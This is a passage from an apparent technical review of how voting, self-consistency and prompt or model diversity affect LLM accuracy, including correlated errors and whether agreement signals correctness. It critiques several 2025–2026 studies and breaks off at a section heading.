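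*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested varied prompts in a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. GPT-OSS-120B ran on one GPU with a five-hour limit. It attempted each problem eight times at temperature 1 and could run Python code in each attempt. A vote that gave more weight to confident attempts chose the answer.

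The baseline gave all eight attempts the same detailed prompt. The mixtures replaced some of the eight copies with prompts for three other strategies: trying small cases first, working backwards from the constraints, and classifying the problem before solving it.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original prompt eight times | 39.3 on average over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7) |
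| Original five times, each other strategy once | 40 |
| Original three times, others 2, 2 and 1 | 40 |
| Each of the four prompts twice | 38 |

This baseline had the same budget as the mixtures, and both averaged 39.3. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but the scores are too noisy to show that. Each mixture ran once, while the baseline's scores ranged from 34 to 42. Three runs are too few to rule out a difference of about two problems in either direction. A prompt that told the model to start with code scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

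The baseline may also include the three mixtures' scores by mistake. The paper lists 21 baseline scores, but its log of submissions contains only 18 baseline runs. The three extra scores are 40, 40 and 38, the same as the mixtures' scores. Without them, the average is still 39.3.

The paper offers two explanations for the lack of any gain. One is that the alternative prompts were weaker. When each was used for all eight attempts, they solved 37, 39 and 36 problems. This explanation is plausible, although each of these tests was run only once. The original prompt was also about 50 lines long, while the others had only a few steps each, so the prompts differed in detail as well as strategy.

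The other explanation is that the attempts were already independent, so varied prompts had no correlation left to remove. Nitarach estimates the correlation between attempts on one problem from the number of right votes, $v$, out of $N$, with $\hat p = v/N$:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

All 19 estimates were negative, which the paper takes as evidence that the errors scatter. But the formula gives the same result whatever the votes are. Taking $v/N$ out of the numerator leaves

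$$\frac{v}{N}\left(\frac{v-1}{N-1}-\frac{v}{N}\right) = \frac{v}{N}\cdot\frac{v-N}{N(N-1)} = -\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N-1}$$

and dividing by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ gives $\hat\rho = -1/(N-1)$. With eight attempts it is always −0.143, and with three it is always −0.5. The values in the paper are exactly those for 3, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 16 attempts.

The estimate is always negative because it compares the votes with their own average. If five of eight votes are right and you pick one of those five, only four of the remaining seven are right, so a second pick is slightly less likely to be right. The formula also can't be used on problems where the attempts were all right or all wrong, which are the cases that would show them succeeding and failing together. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the attempts were independent, but this doesn't affect the scores.

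The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of prompts. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also using eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. The score could also have improved without changing the model or the prompts. According to the competition's hosts, 20 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B include at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, six more than the vote got right. On those problems, the system had usually found the right answer, or would have with more tries, but could not recognize it.

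### Variety with a verifier and with a vote

Varying the prompt is more useful when something other than a vote picks the answer. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-$N$ sampling, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $N$ attempts is right. This assumes a perfect *verifier*, a check that recognizes a right answer regardless of how many attempts gave it, such as a complete set of tests for a program.

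Suppose prompt A is right 10% of the time on one question and 90% of the time on another, and prompt B is the reverse, so the two are equally accurate overall. Ten attempts with prompt A all fail on the first question with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, and almost never all fail on the second, so on average 17% of questions go unsolved. If each prompt gets five attempts instead, all ten fail with probability $0.9^5 \times 0.1^5$, or about six in a million, on either question. The mixture does better because each prompt usually succeeds on the question where the other usually fails.

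Mixing two prompts may not improve the expected score of a vote. Suppose prompt A usually gets one yes/no question right and another wrong, and prompt B does the reverse. A large vote with prompt A alone gets one of the two questions right. An equal mixture of the prompts is right half the time on each question, so each vote is a coin flip and the expected score is the same. With more than two possible answers, the mixture can still do better if the prompts favor different wrong answers.

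The theorem in Wang and colleagues generalizes the verifier half of this example. Let $F_N$ be the share of questions on which all $N$ attempts fail, and $F_\infty$ the share that would remain unsolved with unlimited attempts. Then

$$F_N^{\text{varied}} \le F_\infty^{\text{varied}} + \frac{F_N^{\text{one}} - F_\infty^{\text{one}}}{1 + C_N}$$

where $F_\infty^{\text{varied}}$ is never larger than $F_\infty^{\text{one}}$, and $C_N$ grows at least in proportion to $\mu^2 N/(1+\epsilon)$. Here $\mu$ measures how much the logarithm of the failure probability changes from one prompt to another, and $\epsilon$ limits how much worse any varied prompt can be than the original. Variety helps in two ways: some questions that one prompt would never solve become solvable, and the rest take fewer attempts.

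The ratio $\mu^2/(1+\epsilon)$ expresses what Wang and colleagues call the *diversity–fidelity trade-off*. A prompt should be different enough to lead the model to other solutions, but not so different that its answers get much worse. The theorem assumes that $\epsilon$ is below 1, so for any number of attempts, each varied prompt must leave fewer than twice as many questions unsolved as the original. Many real prompts would fail this condition, which Wang and colleagues treat as a guide for choosing prompts.

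They tested the trade-off by adding five kinds of text to the prompt of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model: unrelated ideas such as baking recipes, loosely related ideas, ideas for solving the question, rewordings of the question, and the question repeated word for word. With 40 attempts per question, ideas for solving the question worked best. Rewordings did less well, and neither unrelated ideas nor exact repetition helped. This suggests that paraphrasing, the most common way to vary a prompt, adds fairly little variety.

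With the same 100 attempts per question, adding ideas from four different models raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 79% on competition mathematics, and from 90.9% to 95.1% on short programming tasks. The share also rose from 78.5% to 87.0% on a multiple-choice test, but that gain is weak evidence because a program that tried every option would score 100%. The 100 attempts don't include the calls that produced the ideas. A separate experiment on programming tasks counted all the text the models wrote, and models given varied prompts still solved more problems with the same amount of text.

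Stronger models gained less. On the programming tasks, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters went from 90.9% to 95.7% when it supplied its own ideas. The version with 72 billion stayed at 96.3%, where it had little room to improve.

When the most common answer won instead, varied prompts did not consistently beat repeating one prompt on 100 competition problems. This is consistent with how pooled voting works. With enough votes, the winner is the answer with the highest average probability across the prompts, and mixing prompts can move the right answer into first place or out of it. Wang and colleagues call voting a failure mode for diversity, but their proof shows only that variety doesn't guarantee a gain. With only 100 problems, the test could also easily have missed a benefit of a few percentage points.

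### When variety pays

Most of these results fit the explanation that varied prompts improve a vote when the model's mistakes depend on the prompt and the added prompts are about as accurate as the original. Varied prompts don't help when repeating one prompt already corrects the mistakes, or when the added prompts are less accurate.

An invented example shows how much each condition matters. Each row compares nine calls to one prompt with three calls to each of three prompts, on yes/no questions. In the first row, every prompt gets the right answer 72% of the time on every question. In the other rows, each prompt makes some questions confusing for the model, and gets the right answer 30% of the time on those and 90% on the rest.

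| How the mistakes arise | One prompt, nine calls | Three prompts, three calls each |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, on every question alike | 92% | 92% |
| The same 30% of questions confuse all three prompts | 73% | 73% |
| A different 30% of questions, chosen at random, confuses each prompt | 73% | 86% |
| As in the row above, but 50% of questions confuse each added prompt | 73% | 75% |
| As in the row above, but 60% of questions confuse each added prompt | 73% | 68% |

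One call to the original prompt is right 72% of the time in every row. In the third row, when one prompt confuses the model, the votes from the other two usually correct the error, which more calls to a single prompt can't do. The last two rows have the same variety, but a single call to an added prompt is right only 60% and 54% of the time, respectively, and the advantage disappears.

The proof experiment resembles the third row. The prompts from the first search gave very different verdicts (one pair disagreed on 51% of the problems), and the second search tuned the final set for balanced accuracy. The earlier gain from reordering four candidate answers fits too, because reordering leaves the question just as easy to understand. The robot that recognized only one wording of each instruction is an extreme case of the last row.

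The olympiad result could belong in the first row, because eight attempts at temperature 1 with code already explore many approaches, or near the fourth, because the other strategies seemed slightly weaker. We can't tell which from the data. The GPT-3.5 result fits only if the paraphrases and the original question were equally good, but the paraphrases may have been better.

The type of question could also explain the pattern. A verdict on a proof can be wrong in only one way, so if a prompt makes the model too lenient, the wrong votes all agree and repeating the prompt makes things worse. An olympiad answer can be wrong in almost 100,000 ways, so the right one can win with a modest share of the votes, and repeating one prompt may be enough. If so, varied prompts are most useful for yes/no decisions and short lists of labels. The GPT-3.5 experiment is evidence against this explanation, because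 varying the prompts helped there on questions with numerical answers. None of these studies varied the type of question while holding the model and the prompts fixed, so they don't settle the matter.

A small number of runs can make mistakes seem to depend on the prompt when they don't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly with either of two prompts. After one run of each, the model will have answered about 25 questions correctly with only the first prompt and about 25 with only the second. The prompts look complementary, but a second run would produce a different set of questions.

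In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested for this illusion using five versions of one model instead of five prompts. The versions' training differed only in its random starting point, and each version answered 240 geometry problems 16 times. A version covered a problem if it got it right at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best version for each problem, with hindsight, covered 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single version.

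To see how much of that was luck, they randomly split all 80 answers to each problem into five groups of 16 and measured the gap again. The random groups had an average gap of 9.6 points, so most of the apparent specialization was chance. When they chose the version for each problem using eight of each version's answers and scored it on its other eight, the advantage shrank to 2.0 points. Mixing the versions while keeping the number of answers the same gave no detectable gain, and neither did voting.

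The same procedure works for prompts because it needs only a record of which answers were right, but it needs many answers. In simulations, the test detected a real advantage of about 5 points only half the time with 16 answers per version, and 90% of the time with 64.

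## When one model's views agree on a wrong answer

Many mistakes persist however the question is worded, so every view gives the same wrong answer, as in the earlier example with nine views. These shared mistakes have several causes, and how often they occur depends heavily on the model and the questions.

### Four causes of wrong agreement

The simplest cause is a false belief, as in the Albany example, where every phrasing would retrieve the same wrong fact.

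A multiple-choice question can also contain a wrong option that the model tends to pick, because exam writers often base wrong options on typical mistakes. Suppose Henry's bicycle problem came with the options 25, 35, 40 and 45. A model that leaves out the second stop gets 40, which is on the list. A model that makes a different mistake and gets 39 will probably also choose 40, the nearest option. Without the list, the two mistakes would produce different answers, and a vote would count them separately.

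A preference for certain positions in a list of options also produces agreement if every view lists the options in the same order.

The question can also be ambiguous. Suppose a shop gives a free gift with any order over $50, and a customer pays $47 for a kettle and $6 for shipping. If the model always includes shipping, every paraphrase of "Is this order over $50?" gets a yes. The shop meant the price of the goods alone, so all the answers are wrong, even though the model's arithmetic is correct. Similarly, when a test's answer key contains an error, the model's answers can agree with each other but not with the key.

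Each cause needs a different remedy. Reordering the options shows whether the model prefers a certain position, and asking without the options removes the tempting wrong option. Stating in the prompt that shipping doesn't count resolves the ambiguity. A false belief is the hardest to correct by prompting, because the model lacks the right information.

### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that a model makes every time. For each question that a model got wrong with greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, they called the error self-consistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors,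 or slightly more.

As models improve, repeated sampling may reveal a smaller share of their errors. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors on a test and repeats 10 of them in every sample, while a large model makes 15 errors and also repeats 10. The large model is more accurate, but 67% of its errors are the same in every sample, compared with 25% of the small model's.

Tan and colleagues also tested ways of spotting wrong answers. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which appear in every sample. The drop almost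 follows from that definition, because no right answer can show more agreement than a self-consistent error.

A classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B did better. On science questions it scored 0.79 for self-consistent errors and 0.92 for errors that varied, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the answers don't. This method requires an open model and labeled examples. The causes of self-consistent errors are uncertain, but Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

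Voting can't correct such errors, and it does harm even when a wrong answer is only the most common one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Two small models answered each question 64 times at temperature 0.7. The 64-sample vote was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

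Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most questions. In a hypothetical test of ten questions, the model is right 20% of the time on six of them, where it usually gives the same wrong answer, and 60% of the time on the other four. Single samples average 36%. A vote over many samples is almost always wrong on the six and almost always right on the four, so it averages about 40%.

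The share of questions that get worse exaggerates the harm from voting, because it counts a fall from 2% to zero the same as a fall from 47% to zero. A user who can't tell which questions will get worse should care about the average. The harm also depends on the model. Llama barely beat random guessing, which scores 25%, and the wrong options in GPQA are meant to be plausible. A stronger model would often be right more than half of the time on a question, and voting would help on those questions.

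If agreement could show which questions to vote on, a user could avoid the harm. Bahuguna tested a rule that takes eight samples, accepts the most common answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64. Choosing the best number of samples for each question, which requires knowing the answers, would have scored 48.6% and 44.0%.

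The rule could hardly have recovered much of that gap. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 usually returns the same answer, so the rule nearly always gives the model's most common answer. The gap comes mostly from questions on which that answer is wrong. If the right answer has probability 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, taking a single sample is best, because it is right 20% of the time, while a vote over 64 is almost never right. Some of the gap is also luck, because Bahuguna chose the number of samples and scored that choice on the same data.

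In the first version of the paper, Bahuguna blamed overconfidence for the failure of this rule and of another based on token probabilities. In the current version, Bahuguna withdraws that explanation and does not explain why agreement fails.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi measures error concentration with the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers to a question, picked at random from the samples, are the same:

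$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$.

Suppose eight samples of the bicycle problem include three right answers and five wrong ones. If the wrong answers are 40, 40, 35, 45 and 5, the index is $2/20 = 0.1$, and the right answer wins by three votes to two. If they are instead 40, 40, 40, 40 and 35, the index is $12/20 = 0.6$, and 40 wins by four votes to three, even though the model is right just as often.

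Althoubi used the index to test how reasoning affects errors, comparing each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The two settings use the same weights (the numbers that training produces), so the comparison avoids the differences in size and training that exist between separate models. Both models answered every question eight times at temperature 0.6. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

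| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

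The index uses only questions with at least two wrong answers. A model with reasoning on has fewer such questions, and they are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on the questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is that they all go in the same direction.

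Reasoning also made the models right more often, which matters more. Voting can fail mainly on questions where fewer than half of the samples are right, and reasoning cut the average share of these questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. When at least one sample on such a question was right, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without, but that difference could be chance.

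On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for four reasoning models and by 3.5 points for four other models. The reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct, but the extra samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

Althoubi suggests that concentrated errors explain why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed. But Bahuguna's models don't have a reasoning mode, so switching reasoning on can't be the cause there.

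The model's confidence doesn't show which votes to trust either. Althoubi tested weighting votes by confidence in 280 combinations of seven methods, eight models and five tests, and it never reliably beat a plain vote. The confidence signals included the probability of the answer token, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The meaning of a signal can even reverse. In the 8B model, a high probability on the answer token predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

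Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities help so little. When a sample of Qwen2.5-7B went against the most common answer to a question, the model typically still rated the letter it chose hundreds of millions of times more likely than any other letter. The model has apparently settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the final letter's probability is high in any sample. High probabilities were slightly more common for right answers across different questions, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question, which are what a vote compares.

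### The same error under different prompts

The results so far come from repeating one prompt, so they don't show how often varied views would share an error.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives evidence on both kinds of agreement. For a graduate course, 53 people each wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and AIME problems, collecting 265,000 samples in total. Ding compared the share of samples that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt style and test, but it was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship.

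The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but its most common answer was right slightly more often (52% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1).

Several people worked on each question, so the data also show whether errors recur when the prompt changes. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement for everyone who tried the question, and on 50% it did so for at least one person. Often only two or three people tried a question. They were classmates who may have shared code, so their prompts were probably more alike than independently written ones. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

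Nobody recorded which versions of the models the class used, so Ding repeated part of the experiment with known versions, one prompt, 48 questions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more than GPT-4.1 mini's (89% compared with 82% on average), but each model was right on 48% of the questions. These are 2025 models without a built-in reasoning mode, so that accuracy figure probably doesn't apply to current models.

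To test how much of the agreement came from the position of the options, Ding ran 48 GPQA questions with 50 samples each in the original order and in two random orders. A model that chose by content would have the same most common answer in every order. This happened on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. High agreement within one order therefore came partly from the order itself, and reordering the options would have revealed this.

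Accuracy also fell when the options were reordered, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain letters doesn't easily explain this, because the right answers were evenly spread over the four letters in the original order. The models may have seen the questions with the options in that order during training, or the drop may be chance, since 48 questions leave a wide margin of error.

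### Agreement from a single preference

If 70% of samples give the same wrong answer, the simplest explanation is that the model gives that answer with probability 0.7 and each sample is an independent draw. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explains all of the agreement on wrong answers.

1. Take a run of samples whose most common answer was wrong.
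2. From other runs on the same question, estimate how often the model gives the right answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate many runs of independent draws with those probabilities, and keep the ones whose most common answer is wrong.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulated runs by the average agreement in the real ones.

A result of 1 means that the model's preferences on each question explain all of the agreement. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the result was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. For new samples from five open-weight models, drawn using a fixed procedure, it was 1.00 to 1.06 on both tests. Some values are slightly above 1 because the estimates in step 2 are noisy.

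For the open models, then, agreement on a wrong answer is what independent draws produce when the distribution favors that answer, and in that case more samples make the vote worse. The gap in the GPT-4.1 data may come from differences between people's prompts. If three prompts each lead to a different wrong answer in 90% of samples, every run shows 90% agreement. But when the other two runs are pooled, each one's most common answer makes up only 45% of the samples, so the simulated runs agree only about 50% of the time, and the result is 0.56.

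If that is the explanation, some of the wrong answers on AIME depended on the prompt, and a vote across several people's prompts would have exposed them. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the GPT-4.1 runs and the open-model runs differ in both the models and how the samples were collected.

### Newer models and varied prompts

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of agreement between views on wrong answers. It tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. Another model changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants of each kind. Each comparison covers the original question and the three variants of one kind.

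The answer was wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 comparisons (8.7%). In 1,213 of those, or 60%, the four answers scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1. The score for multiple-choice questions is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $H$ is their entropy, which is zero when all of them match. With four answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and a unanimous set scores 1, and nothing falls in between. A threshold of 0.8 therefore means unanimity on these questions.

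This also affects two of the paper's other findings. The share of comparisons that were consistent but wrong barely changed as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 1. The paper presents this as evidence that the result is robust, but on multiple-choice questions the share couldn't have changed. The paper also reports that all the variants gave the same wrong answer in 77.7% of the consistent errors, but for multiple choice the threshold guarantees this. The other 22.3% probably come from questions with numerical answers, which can be close without being identical.

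The 60% figure still means that most of these models' errors on finance questions persisted through three changes of the same kind. Paraphrasing, translating and reordering each left the model consistently wrong in about 4% to 6% of comparisons. Each comparison used only one kind of change, so mixing several kinds might have caught more errors.

*Same Question, Different Answers* found that models often alternated between right and wrong answers to paraphrases of the same question. Across 13 models and four tests of facts and mathematics, the mismatch rate reached more than 23%. Models also often got at least one paraphrase right, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't always retrieve it. But a vote only produces the right answer if that answer is the most common one.

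### What agreement is still good for

Even with these errors, answers with high agreement were wrong less often than the others in most of the experiments. The table compares the error rates of the two groups. High agreement means a score of at least 0.8 for the finance questions, at least 80% of samples agreeing for the GPT-4.1 models, and at least 75% for the two small models. The lower-agreement figures in the GPT-4.1 rows are derived from each model's overall accuracy.

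| Models and questions | What varied | Wrong when agreement was high | Wrong when it was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | The prompt | 6% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, GPQA | Samples of one prompt | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Samples of one prompt | 48% | about 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Samples of one prompt | 47% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | Samples of one prompt | 71% | 68% |

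Agreement was informative in every row except the last, but the error rate among high-agreement answers ranged from 6% to 71%. A threshold that works for one model and set of questions can't be carried over to another. Accepting only the high-agreement answers to the finance questions would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Guessing explains part of Llama's result. On a multiple-choice test, nothing in the samples distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out the resulting limit for a model that either knows an answer or guesses at random. If the model is right with probability $a$, and a guess is right with probability $c$, it knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions, and the highest possible AUROC for agreement follows:

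$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

Llama's vote was right on 31.3% of GPQA's four-option questions. If each vote was either reliably right or a random guess, about 8% were reliably right, and even a signal that perfectly separated those from the guesses would have reached an AUROC of only about 0.63. On Althoubi's mix of tests, agreement among eight samples from the Qwen3 models reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.96, and it was slightly less informative with reasoning on.

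Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. A stopping rule only has to predict how the full vote will turn out, and it can do that even when the vote is wrong. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the samples reach a consensus, and it averaged 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 with the same error rate. Bahuguna's eight-sample rule did not improve accuracy, but it used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama.

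We can also use agreement to decide which questions to send to a more expensive model, but this helps only if that model is better at them. In Ding's simulation, sending low-agreement questions to the larger GPT-4.1 gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for everything gave 40%. GPT-4.1 was no more accurate on these questions.

### Asking about related facts

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%, so even perfect agreement on a right answer didn't mean the model would keep to it.

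To find out which answers would hold up, they wrote about eight related questions for each fact, such as things that must be true for the fact to hold or that follow from it. They combined the results in a score called neighbor-consistency belief:

$$S = p^* \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $p^*$ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, $p_i$ is how often it answers related question $i$ correctly, and $m$ is the number of related questions. Suppose a model always answers the main question correctly and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 50% and 20% of the time. The product of those four rates is 0.1 and its fourth root is 0.56, so the score is 0.56. Repeating the main question instead of asking related ones would have given a perfect score.

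Across four models, accuracy fell less on facts with high scores than on facts with low ones, even though the models had answered the main question perfectly in both groups. For example, misleading messages from other AI agents lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 17.6 points on the top 35% of facts and by 28.8 points on the bottom 35%.

Calculating the score requires knowing the correct answers to all the related questions. Xu and colleagues used it only on facts that the models already had right, so they didn't test whether it can catch a false belief. Related questions could still help without an answer key, because the answers can contradict each other. A user who doubts the answer about Albany could ask for the population of each city separately. If the model gives a larger number for Albany, New York, that contradicts its claim about Georgia. But if it has also learned a wrong population that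 fits the claim, the answers will agree and the error will remain hidden.

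## Whether adding other models makes agreement more trustworthy

When one model makes the same mistake however the question is worded, asking a different model may help. A model from another company may have learned the right fact about Albany. This helps less the more often different models give the same wrong answer to the same question.

### How often models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which researchers at Stanford run, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032. Averaged over all pairs of models, the rate was 60% on Helm, where picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most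 questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Even independent models can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models, when wrong, independently chose one tempting option 60% of the time and each of two others 20% of the time, they would agree on 44% of their shared errors. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models, but agreeing on a wrong answer harms a vote either way.

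Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although no public statement connects the two. A model from a second company may therefore be close to a copy of the first.

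An answer that two models agree on is still more reliable than one model's answer. Suppose each model is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on a third of those, so only 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions and, as on Helm, agree in 60% of those cases. They then agree on a wrong answer to 7.2% of questions and on the right answer to 72%, so 9% of the agreed answers are wrong. That is less than half the 20% error rate of one model alone, but more than four times the 2% expected if their errors were independent.

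Models occasionally agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from the ten-option test MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got "wrong". On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option, and in six of those seven, the marked answer was wrong or more than one option was right. Most of the 160 questions had a sound answer key.

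### Polling five models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes answers more truthful when no program can check them. They used five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters and four sets of yes/no questions:

- **BoolQ:** 100 factual questions.
- **Com2Sense:** 100 short scenarios, where the model says whether each makes sense.
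- **Predict-the-Future:** 100 forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended.
- **Humanity's Last Exam (HLE):** the 35 questions in this expert-level test that have yes/no answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had each of five models answer every question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0. They also pooled the five models' answers at temperature 1.0, which gave 125 votes per question. They compared five rules for choosing an answer. The first picks the most common answer, and the second picks the answer with the highest stated confidence. The third weights votes by stated confidence, and the fourth weights them by how popular the model predicted the answer would be. The fifth, the surprisingly popular rule, compares the actual votes with the predicted ones.

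The table averages their results for the separate models at temperature 1, as percentages of right answers.

| Test | One answer | Most common | Most confident | Weighted by confidence | Weighted by predicted popularity | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 74 |
| Com2Sense (four models) | 64 | 46 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 50 |
| Predict-the-Future | 51 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 50 |
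| HLE | 20 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 19 |

No rule consistently beat a single answer, even with all five models pooled. But the individual tests are weaker evidence than this suggests.

The drop in accuracy on Com2Sense looks like an error in processing the answers. The most common answer was 23 to 24 points less accurate than a single answer for three of the models and 1.5 points more accurate for the fourth. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, was right in 62.5% of single answers but only 38.9% of votes. For both figures to be true, its single answers must have been right at least 38% of the time, on average, on the questions where its vote was wrong. Votes that close often change when repeated. By a rough calculation, the most common answer should have changed between the two temperatures for about 30 of the 400 combinations of model and question, but it changed for only 6.

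The simpler explanation for the low scores on HLE is that the test includes only questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly. On yes/no questions, this selects cases in which models lean toward the wrong answer, so any rule that follows the models will score far below 50%.

On the forecasts, every method scored about 50%, as expected if no model had useful information about the events. On the remaining dataset, BoolQ, three of the rules gained about two points, but with 100 questions a difference of that size could easily be chance.

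Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favorable setting for polling. Such questions make it easy to compare rules for combining answers, but wrong answers can't split among many options, as they can on open-ended questions, where that split helps the correct answer win the vote. The prompts also asked for yes or no without reasoning, so voting had little room to improve on greedy decoding. The results are good evidence that polling isn't a dependable way to find the truth, but the experiment is too small and narrow to show that it never helps. It also included no closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

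Self-consistency raised accuracy on school math problems without any check on the answers, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that polling works in mathematics because programs can check them. In their test, which took 200 samples for each of 128 competition problems, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the wrong responses. When several models got the same problem wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time, even without a list of options to choose from.

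The version at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML has a new title, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, and a more cautious summary, which concludes that polling usually doesn't make answers more truthful but that agreement may still be useful as a warning sign that a question needs checking. On ordinary questions, that advice would often lead a user to check the wrong questions, because in most of the experiments on single models, answers with high agreement were wrong less often than the rest.

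### The surprisingly popular answer

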